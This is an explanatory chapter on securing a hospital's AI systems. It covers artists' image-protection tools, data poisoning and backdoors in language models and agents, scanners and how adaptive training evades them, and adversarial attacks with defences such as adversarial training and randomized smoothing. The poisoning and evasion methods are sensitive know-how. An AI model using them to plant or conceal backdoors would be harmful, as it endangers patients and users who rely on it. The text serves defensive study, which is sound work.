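People will disagree about which systems are unjust. Flechais and Chalhoub describe a test from European human rights law that requires any infringement of a right to have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. The last condition matters most where a government writes its own surveillance laws, because it can then easily meet the first.

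Albert and colleagues want companies that sell machine learning to turn away customers with poor human rights records, and to refuse to harden systems against people whose rights are at risk. They concede that similar voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping abuses of commercial spyware. They also propose that products log how customers use them and what attacks the products face. This could backfire, because the police force in the example could use a log of attacks to help identify the people who resisted.

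### Artists who alter their own images

Artists have taken up this kind of resistance on a large scale. A person can imitate an illustrator by adjusting an image-generating model with as few as 20 of the illustrator's pictures. This takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics processor, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023). Shan and Cryan's team at the University of Chicago built a program, also called Glaze, that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style.

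Glaze relies on a feature extractor, the part of an image model that turns a picture x into a list of numbers, Φ(x), describing its content and style. The program chooses a different style and produces a version of the picture in it, x_T. It then looks for a small change δ that minimises the distance between

Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T)

while keeping the visible difference below a set limit. People see almost the original picture, but the model receives numbers close to those of the other style. The choice of style involves a compromise, which *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. A style too close to the artist's own gives weak protection, and one too far away leaves visible marks.

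Shan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 people, nearly all of them artists. Over 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those had removed or reduced it because of AI imitation, or expected to. Of that group, 55% thought a smaller online presence would significantly hurt their careers. Professional artists shared the survey in their own networks, so it probably over-represents people already worried about AI. The comments show more clearly than the percentages what the artists objected to. One participant would have had "no problem" with AI training if companies asked permission and paid. In Formosa and colleagues' terms, this objection concerns autonomy and justice.

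The same laboratory's Nightshade goes further by altering pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns false associations, for example that a dog looks like a cat. Under the classification the hospital uses, this is data poisoning. Its makers argue that companies can ignore opt-out lists without consequence. Boing Boing's *Nightshade a new tool artists can use to poison AI models* (2024) reports that their aim is "not to break models" but to raise the cost of training on unlicensed work until buying licences becomes a realistic alternative.

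The artists have a good case. They don't break into any system, they alter only their own work, and a company can avoid the effect by asking for a clean copy. Their other options for keeping pictures out of training are lawsuits, which take years, and no longer showing the pictures to potential customers. Glaze is easier to defend than Nightshade because it mainly hinders people who want to copy the artist using it. Nightshade can also spoil results for users of the model who have never copied anyone, although getting a picture of a cat instead of a dog does them little harm.

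Other forms of poisoning could do more harm to bystanders. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, examined the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to programs that collect training data. They found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A standard set of training-data filters accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. Pages from such tools have reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. This does not prove that any model has learned from them, but one that did could write faulty hospital software and harm patients who had no part in taking the data.

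Poisoning is a minority tactic even among opponents of AI. In the online communities that Zhang and colleagues studied, it made up 4.6% of the actions against AI that people discussed or reported, and altering images as Glaze does was far more common. Artists can also withhold their work, a "data strike" that puts no false information into anyone's model. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, mentions writers of fan fiction who removed their stories from public view.

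Some researchers reject poisoning outright. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes a test of whether poisoned datasets could lead AI systems to produce fraudulent science. The team kept its datasets off the public internet and does not advocate the technique "under any circumstances". That rule suits scientific data, which strangers rely on to be true. It is harder to apply to an illustrator's own drawings, because nobody has a right to use them as training data just because they are online.

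The tools also protect less than artists may think. In 2023 Shan and colleagues reported that Glaze worked more than 85% of the time against the countermeasures they tried. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns the patterns these tools leave and removes them. According to the University of Cambridge, the program detected pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, and people had by then downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times. Foerster and colleagues published the weakness so that artists would know about it and others would build something better. But artists cannot recall a picture after posting it, so a company can keep its copy until someone finds a way to remove the protection.

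### Whose loss counts as theft

The artists' dispute also shows how loosely people use the phrase "data theft". The University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy*, a podcast episode about Glaze and Nightshade, uses "AI data theft" for what AI companies do to artists. Nolte and colleagues read the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement as covering theft of a company's model weights. Some AI companies complain of theft when a rival trains a model on their model's answers. A patient is more likely to take the phrase to mean a stranger reading their medical record.

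There is some reason to suspect that a duty to prevent data theft mostly protects corporate property. A supplier could guard its model's weights closely, leave its customers' chat logs in an open folder, and still claim to take theft seriously. It could also cite trade secrecy to refuse to tell a researcher why its model makes certain errors.

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their property, and the same security measures often protect patients too, since the weights of a medical model may retain traces of their data. But while a company may publish its own secrets or decide they are not worth the expense of protecting, it has no such freedom with patients' secrets. Where the interests conflict, as when secrecy about a model hides a danger to patients, the patients' interests take priority under the argument from harm.

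Personal data can also be misused without being stolen. Flechais and Chalhoub describe the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which a privacy violation is a flow of information that breaks the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects that the nurse will know but an employer will not. In *Towards a Privacy and Security-Aware Framework for Ethical AI*, Korobenko, Nikiforova and Sharma (2024) cite Google's 2019 Project Nightingale as a case of access to sensitive patient information without proper authorisation. Google had received the records from the hospital chain Ascension under a contract that both companies defended as lawful, so defences against intruders would not have prevented the transfer. On Nissenbaum's theory, the transfer could violate privacy even if the contract was lawful, because the patients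 had confided in their doctors, not in Google.

### What the hospital should settle first

Before paying to protect a system, the hospital should decide whether the system ought to exist. The classifier clearly should, since it moves urgent cases up the queue and radiologists still read the images. The assistant is useful too, but it does not need to search every record in the building to answer one patient. A version limited to that patient's record would be easier to justify and protect. Suppose the managers add a program that reads messages for signs that a patient will pay late, and moves those patients down the queue. Patients would have good reason to word their messages to fool it. Protecting the program against this would entrench an injustice, so the hospital should withdraw it and keep the messages confidential in the meantime.

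The hospital then needs to know who is exposed if a system fails. Those exposed include patients who have never used the assistant but whose records it can search, and former patients whose X-rays trained the classifier. Few of them had any say. Flechais and Chalhoub warn against the "technocratic fallacy", the belief that only technical people should decide about technical risks. Engineers can estimate how likely a leak is, but patients' representatives should help decide whether that likelihood is acceptable.

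Whoever protects an AI system also has to decide who may test its defences, and good intentions alone are a poor guide. Formosa and colleagues recount the case of Randal Schwartz, a system administrator at Intel who ran a password-cracking program without permission and cracked 48 of 600 passwords, including a vice president's. He seems to have been acting in Intel's interest, but a colleague reported him before he could present his findings, and a court convicted him of three felonies. The convictions were set aside in 2007. Testers can also endanger bystanders. Flechais and Chalhoub describe ENCORE, a project that measured censorship by making people's web browsers contact blocked sites without their knowledge, which could have drawn repressive governments' attention to them.

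Forbidding outside tests would leave weaknesses for criminals to find. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They propose that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds conditions, including that testers disclose flaws responsibly and do not take or misuse sensitive information. It also notes that companies can make such promises by contract without waiting for a law.

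The hospital could publish a policy along these lines. It would give testers accounts with invented patients, and require them to stop if they reach a real record and to report flaws privately before disclosing them publicly. In return, it would promise not to take legal action and set a deadline for its own response. The hospital cannot give permission on behalf of the company that supplies the language model, so it should get that company's agreement before inviting anyone to attack the assistant.

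Patients may also have reasons to resist. Not wanting an X-ray used for training is a legitimate objection, and the hospital should offer a simple way to refuse that does not affect the patient's care. A patient who distrusts the assistant should be able to reach a nurse instead. If those options work, there is little excuse for adding an altered image to the archive, because it could cause the classifier to miss another patient's pneumonia. If the hospital offers no way to refuse, it will find it harder to condemn patients who look for their own way to do so.

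## Keeping corrupted data and components out of training

The training program treats every image and label in the hospital's archive as correct, so the hospital has to keep bad ones out. The supplier of the assistant's language model has to do the same with text from the web. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts the defences by whether they act before, during or after training.

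### How a few bad examples change a model

Suppose someone relabels 100 of the hospital's pneumonia images as clear. Thousands of correctly labelled images push the weights the other way, so the classifier becomes only a little less accurate overall. The hospital has a fair chance of noticing this when it tests the classifier on images whose labels it trusts. Spammers have tried to damage Gmail's filter in this way. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, described at least four large attempts within a few months to report masses of spam as legitimate mail, so that the filter would learn to let it through.

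A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose the 100 relabelled images also have a small white square in one corner, and no other image does. Logistic regression, a very simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, shows why a few examples can be enough. Training programs work through the data in small batches, and for each batch the slope of the loss with respect to the weight of feature j is

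(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ

where n is the number of images in the batch, pᵢ the predicted probability of pneumonia for image i, yᵢ its label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for clear) and xᵢⱼ the value of the feature. Let the feature be 1 if the square is present and 0 if it is absent. Every ordinary image then contributes zero, and only the poisoned images move this weight, always towards "clear". Adding ordinary images to the archive makes the poisoned ones rarer but does nothing to cancel them.

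Large networks are less neatly organized, but they too can learn a rule for the square. They can still classify images without it as accurately as before, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the rule.

### The 250-document study and what followed

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test so far of how many poisoned documents a language model can absorb (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model would mean an implausible number of documents. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned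 documents.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The team measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so their number mattered far more than their share. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

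Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the team chose it because it is easy to measure right after pretraining, the first round of training on general text. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that developers do next. In a related experiment, continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic adds in its summary that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all.

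Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that strangers post in comment sections would get that far. They inserted the comments into stored copies of web pages, so as not to harm real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of one openly documented data pipeline:

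0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The result, 0.13% of pages, means an attacker would fail in nearly every attempt, but it is still about twice Wikipedia's share of a large open training set. The true figure may be lower, because the estimate leaves out protections against automated posting that aren't visible in stored pages.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three small models, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the more effective of two triggers worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% in the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests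 of ability.

At 0.1%, that attack used roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. With only 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the agent ran the command on just 1.4% of prompts. A few hundred documents can make a model produce nonsense, but nobody has shown that so few can make an agent do something dangerous after realistic training.

Graf and colleagues found a different trend with size. They planted a general preference for one company over another, and later clean training removed more of it from larger models than from smaller ones. One possible reason is that ordinary examples can weaken a general preference but seldom contain anything that would weaken a response to a rare trigger. The two teams also used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

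### False medical facts

Plausible errors in training data are more dangerous to a hospital than gibberish. In *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues described a simulated attack in which they added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government's patient-safety agency. NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, puts the amount at 0.001% of the training data.

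The standard open tests of medical language models did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, so the hospital cannot treat a supplier's high test scores as evidence of clean data. It worked better to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but that figure does not measure how many correct statements it would wrongly flag.

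### Recording where data came from and sealing the files

For each X-ray, the hospital should record which scanner took it, which clinic sent it, who labelled it and who changed the entry afterwards. If a clinic turns out to have sent doctored images, the hospital can then find them all, remove them and retrain the model. Without records, it would have to treat the whole archive as suspect. The hospital can also use the records to spot images that no known scanner produced. The records do not stop a radiologist from mislabelling images under their own name.

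Records for web text are less detailed, because a web address identifies a site but not the author of each passage. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare successive copies of a page to spot added text. The hospital cannot do any of this for its assistant, but it can ask which collections the supplier used and whether the supplier could trace and remove a bad source.

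A record is useful only if the file has not changed since the record was made. The hospital can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same number. It computes the hash when it approves the training set, then again just before training, and compares the two. An attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash can defeat this check, so the hospital should store the hash separately from the file or add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.

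Hashes also help protect public datasets that list web addresses instead of containing files. Graf and colleagues describe earlier research in which attackers could buy an address listed in such a dataset and so control what later users downloaded from it. Checking each download against a stored hash would reveal the switch, but it would also reject pages that their owners had edited innocently. A hash or signature cannot show that the content was sound when it was hashed or signed. If a poisoned image enters the archive before the hospital approves the training set, it gets a valid signature along with the rest.

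### Checking downloaded models and libraries

Hospital engineers who build a classifier usually start from a published image model and rely on dozens of free software libraries. An attacker may have tampered with the model or any of the libraries.

Some model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, although researchers may have uploaded some of them as experiments. The hospital can insist on a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and descriptions of them. If it has to open a file in another format, it should scan the file first and open it on an isolated machine that holds no patient data.

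In the last week of December 2022, people who installed the test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on Linux also received a malicious package that copied files from their machines. An attacker had published it on a public index under the name of one of PyTorch's own components, and the installer gave the public copy priority. A fixed list of approved versions with their hashes would have blocked the package, but such a list gives no protection if a version was already malicious when it was approved. It also delays security fixes until someone reviews them, so the hospital has to assign someone to review them.

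A file of model weights contains only numbers, but it can still hold a backdoor or false information. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted incorrect biomedical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They tested 1,025 of these facts, and the model performed as before on other biomedical tasks. If the original developer signs the weights, a customer can detect changes made by a middleman, but the signature doesn't protect against a developer that is dishonest or used bad training data.

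### Filtering the training data

Filters flag examples that stand out, such as an image whose label disagrees with those of similar images. They are good at catching careless attacks and honest mistakes. A strict filter also discards genuine images of rare conditions, because they also look unusual.

The hospital can also ask a second radiologist to reread a random sample. If the archive holds 50,000 images and the radiologist checks 1,000 of them, or 2%, the chance of finding at least one of m poisoned images is about

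1 − 0.98^m

This is 64% for 50 poisoned images and 18% for 10. The calculation assumes that the radiologist recognises a bad image on sight, which is reasonable for a wrong label but less so for a faint mark.

Filters for web text mostly judge quality, so they can miss poisoned text that is well written. This is why the faulty code that Poison Fountain serves to data collectors as a protest passed standard filters nearly as often as genuine code. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary-looking documents, which gave filters little to detect. Because a small amount of poison can be enough, a filter has to catch almost all of it. Some developers have another model rewrite their training text, but Graf and colleagues found that this removed strange strings while preserving about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

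Knowing how an attack works does not guarantee that a defender can stop it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that examine the training data, including versions in which the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. It concluded that poisoning can survive these defences.

### Testing a finished model for backdoors

A customer who never sees the training data can still examine the model. Microsoft has built a scanner that extracts memorised text from a language model and looks for recurring strings that change its behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5%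 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner relies on the trigger being a particular string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a scanner that reconstructs triggers on 18 models poisoned without a trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained pieces of the planted content. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model had anything to do with it.

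In the broadest comparison, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender can read the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that search automatically for a trigger never found it. Trying candidate words one by one found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but only after the team had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates, which no hospital could do. Some of the poisoned models had also become unusually easy to talk out of their restrictions in general, and a customer can test for that without knowing the trigger.

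Attackers can also prepare for a known test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) introduced a method that uses only a model's weights and correctly identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then tried an adaptive attack, one designed to evade a specific defence, by penalising the model during training for showing the pattern the method detects. The method failed on both models, and the backdoors still worked. A hospital should run such scans because they cost little compared with a breach, but a clean result rules out only the backdoors that the scan can find.

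### Letting separately trained classifiers vote

One defence has a mathematical guarantee and works without identifying the poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, so adding a poisoned example does not move any others. At worst, it gives the attacker control of one classifier and its vote.

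Suppose the hospital uses 50 parts, and for a certain X-ray 32 classifiers vote "clear" and 18 vote "pneumonia". Each vote an attacker switches takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser, so the gap of 14 shrinks by two. After six switches the count is 26 to 24 and the result stands. A seventh makes it 25 to 25. In general, the result survives

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

added or removed examples, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not. The hospital would sensibly settle ties in favour of "pneumonia", because an unnecessary early reading does less harm than a missed illness. A 32 to 18 result of "clear" then survives six poisoned examples, and the same result for "pneumonia" survives seven.

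Altering an existing image counts as removing one example and adding another. The altered image may land in a different part of the training data, so it can affect two votes. A guarantee against six additions therefore covers only three alterations. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The guarantee does not ensure that the original vote was right.

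The method reduces accuracy because each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Ordinary classifiers trained on the whole collection routinely exceed 90% accuracy. With the data split into 50 parts, the vote was right 70.2% of the time, with 250 parts 55.7%, and with 1,000 parts 44.5%. The 50-part version correctly classified half of the test images with a guarantee against nine added or removed examples, which is 0.018% of the collection. That is a large loss of accuracy for protection against a small attack. A much better method may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, voting with the most data-efficient classifiers comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

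The hospital could get better results by protecting only the labels. If it trusts the images because they came straight from its own scanners, each classifier can first learn general visual features from all the images without labels, then use only the labels in its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, this version reached 90.3% accuracy with 250 parts, and half of the test images were safe against 124 changed labels. This method would not protect against doctored images from another clinic.

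Voting is much harder to apply to a language model, which writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that changing one token changes the odds of every later one, so guaranteeing each token separately does not protect the sentence. The models can vote on every token in turn, but then all of them must finish one token before any can start the next. If they vote on whole phrases instead, small differences in wording split the vote and weaken the guarantee.

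Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model, each on 100 examples, and had them vote on the right tool for a request. For the typical request, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to force a wrong choice. However, an answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running the copies side by side would remove the delay but require far more hardware. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies began from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote.

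## Testing and hardening a model against manipulated inputs

Even if the training data are clean, someone who cannot touch the hospital's archive may still be able to alter an image on its way to the classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that changes people could hardly see made a network misclassify an image. The same altered image could also fool a second network trained on different examples, so an attacker can prepare it using their own model. Instructions hidden in text pose a similar problem for the assistant but require different defences.

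### How small changes add up

Suppose the classifier were linear, meaning that it multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

It would return "pneumonia" if the score s was above zero and "clear" otherwise. An attacker who wants a false "clear" darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, and together they lower it by

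ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

With 10,000 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.02, the score falls by 2. An image that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so its label changes from "pneumonia" to "clear". In logistic regression, the estimated probability of pneumonia would drop from 82% to 38%. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no pixel has changed by more than about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

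Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less than an attack does, because most of the changes cancel out. If an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight has a size of 0.01, and each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. A hospital that tests its classifier on grainy images therefore learns almost nothing about how the classifier would perform under attack. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random changes, shows ordinarily trained networks falling to about 0% accuracy under deliberate attack.

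Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed the linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the test images. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 in the direction that most increased the model's error, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

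Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The attacker computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that most convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, are vulnerable to small adversarial changes to their inputs, so the weakness does not seem to come from careless training.

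### Altered X-rays

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked a classifier that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The classifier was right on 94.9% of unaltered images. An attack with full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to 0%, using changes of at most 0.02 per pixel that the team could not see. When they prepared the attack on a separately trained model of the same design, the original classifier got only 15.1% right. An attacker could often guess the design, because most medical image classifiers start from one of a few published models.

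The team also made a patch, a conspicuous pattern that works on any patient's image. A patch prepared on another model reduced accuracy to 9.7%, while a patch cut from a real X-ray left it at 92.1%. A radiologist would notice such a patch, but software that handles images without human review might not reject it.

Newer attacks leave fewer traces. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image-generating model to redraw each X-ray, adjusting the numbers that represent the model's text prompt until the classifier made a mistake. For one classifier covering 15 diseases, the attack reduced the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) from 0.80 to 0.44. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.

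A clinician read 95.9% of the redrawn images the same way as the originals in a test with one disease, but only 73.8% in the test with many diseases. For the remaining images in the second test, about a quarter, the redrawing may have changed what the image showed, so a different answer from the classifier was not clearly wrong. Pal and colleagues describe the clinical review as an initial one. Their attack used the classifier's gradients, and they did not test whether the images would fool a model the attacker could not inspect.

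### Stickers on road signs

A sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances and angles, on a camera the attacker has never seen, whereas an altered X-ray file reaches a classifier exactly as the attacker left it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four commercial car models, using three published attacks that they rebuilt and prepared on public models.

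Of 30 combinations of attack, car and sign, 28 had no effect and two worked in all three runs. The 6.67% success rate was far below the 51.6% average in the original studies. The two successes still matter because anyone who knew which car they worked on could repeat them. The team drove at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, so the results may differ in traffic or bad weather.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign, the attacker therefore has to succeed every time the camera could detect it. If the camera gets 20 independent chances and the sticker has a 90% chance of working each time, the sign stays hidden with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign has to be detected only once, so one that works 10% of the time would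 register with a probability of about 88% over the same 20 chances. Real camera frames are not independent, which makes the difference smaller.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The tests do show that accuracy figures for a model on its own can be a poor guide to the complete product. This is awkward for regulators because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act sets its cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, while most machine-learning research tests models.

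### Training on the worst case

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers to the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim as a minimum over a maximum. Applied to the hospital's images, the training program looks for weights w that achieve

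min over w of (1/n) Σ [ max over δ in S of ℓ(f_w(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

where δ is a change to the image and S is the set of permitted changes, for example all those that move no pixel by more than ε. The rest is the ordinary training sum. The program works through it as follows:

1. It takes a batch of labelled X-rays and adds a small random change to each.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel a short step in the direction that raises the loss.
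3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, the program brings it back to the limit. It repeats the second and third steps several times.
4. It shifts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and goes on to the next batch.

For a linear classifier, the program can calculate the worst change exactly. The pneumonia image that scored 1.5 counts as if it had scored −0.5, so the loss stays high until training either raises the score well above 2 or shrinks the weights that the attacker exploits. For a deep network, the program can only search for the worst change. Mądry and colleagues started their search from many random points and kept finding changes with similar losses, which suggested that these changes were close to the worst. A better search could still find a change that training missed.

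The defence also requires roughly eleven times as much computation for training when each batch involves ten search steps. Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation but barely helps. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples. Two networks trained on images with random noise still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

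Adversarial training protects best against the changes used in training. Pal and colleagues retrained their classifier with a mix of adversarial images, 75% of them redrawn. Its AUROC under their attack rose from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below the original 0.80. Blurring the images or compressing the files raised it only to about 0.46.

### A guaranteed radius

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that does not depend on how clever the attacker is. The hospital would add random noise to an X-ray many times, run the classifier on every noisy copy, and take the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than

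R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability of the most common answer on noisy copies and pB that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier returns "pneumonia" for 90% of noisy copies and "clear" for 10%, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

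The proof works because a small shift in the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift. Even for that one, the share of "pneumonia" answers after a shift of length d is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ is the proportion of the bell curve below a given point. A shift of 0.4 leaves at least 68% of the answers at "pneumonia". At 0.64 the share reaches 50% and the guarantee ends. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so the method can be applied to a network of any size.

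The radius is a distance calculated by squaring every pixel's change, adding the squares and taking the square root. In the linear example, the attacker changed 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, a distance of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. That is about three times the guaranteed radius, so the certificate would not cover this nearly invisible attack. A larger σ can extend the radius, but it also hides details the classifier needs.

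On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. The same smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images. At a radius of 2, the guaranteed share was 19%. Later researchers improved on these results by using a separate model to remove some of the noise before classification.

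The hospital also cannot know pA exactly, so it estimates a cautious lower limit from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance of a false guarantee. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that this chance is typically below 0.1%, but that each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs. If one run took a hundredth of a second, 10,000 runs would take 100 seconds unless the hospital spread them over several processors. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

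*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher guaranteed accuracy. The method uses a linear approximation of the model around each image, so a buyer should ask how the guarantee accounts for errors in that approximation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) concludes that smoothing still works best for large models and datasets, and examines ways to run it less often.

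### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate means that the answer would stay the same for any image within the radius, not that the answer is correct or that nobody has tampered with the image. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. All of its answers would be certified, even though many would be wrong.

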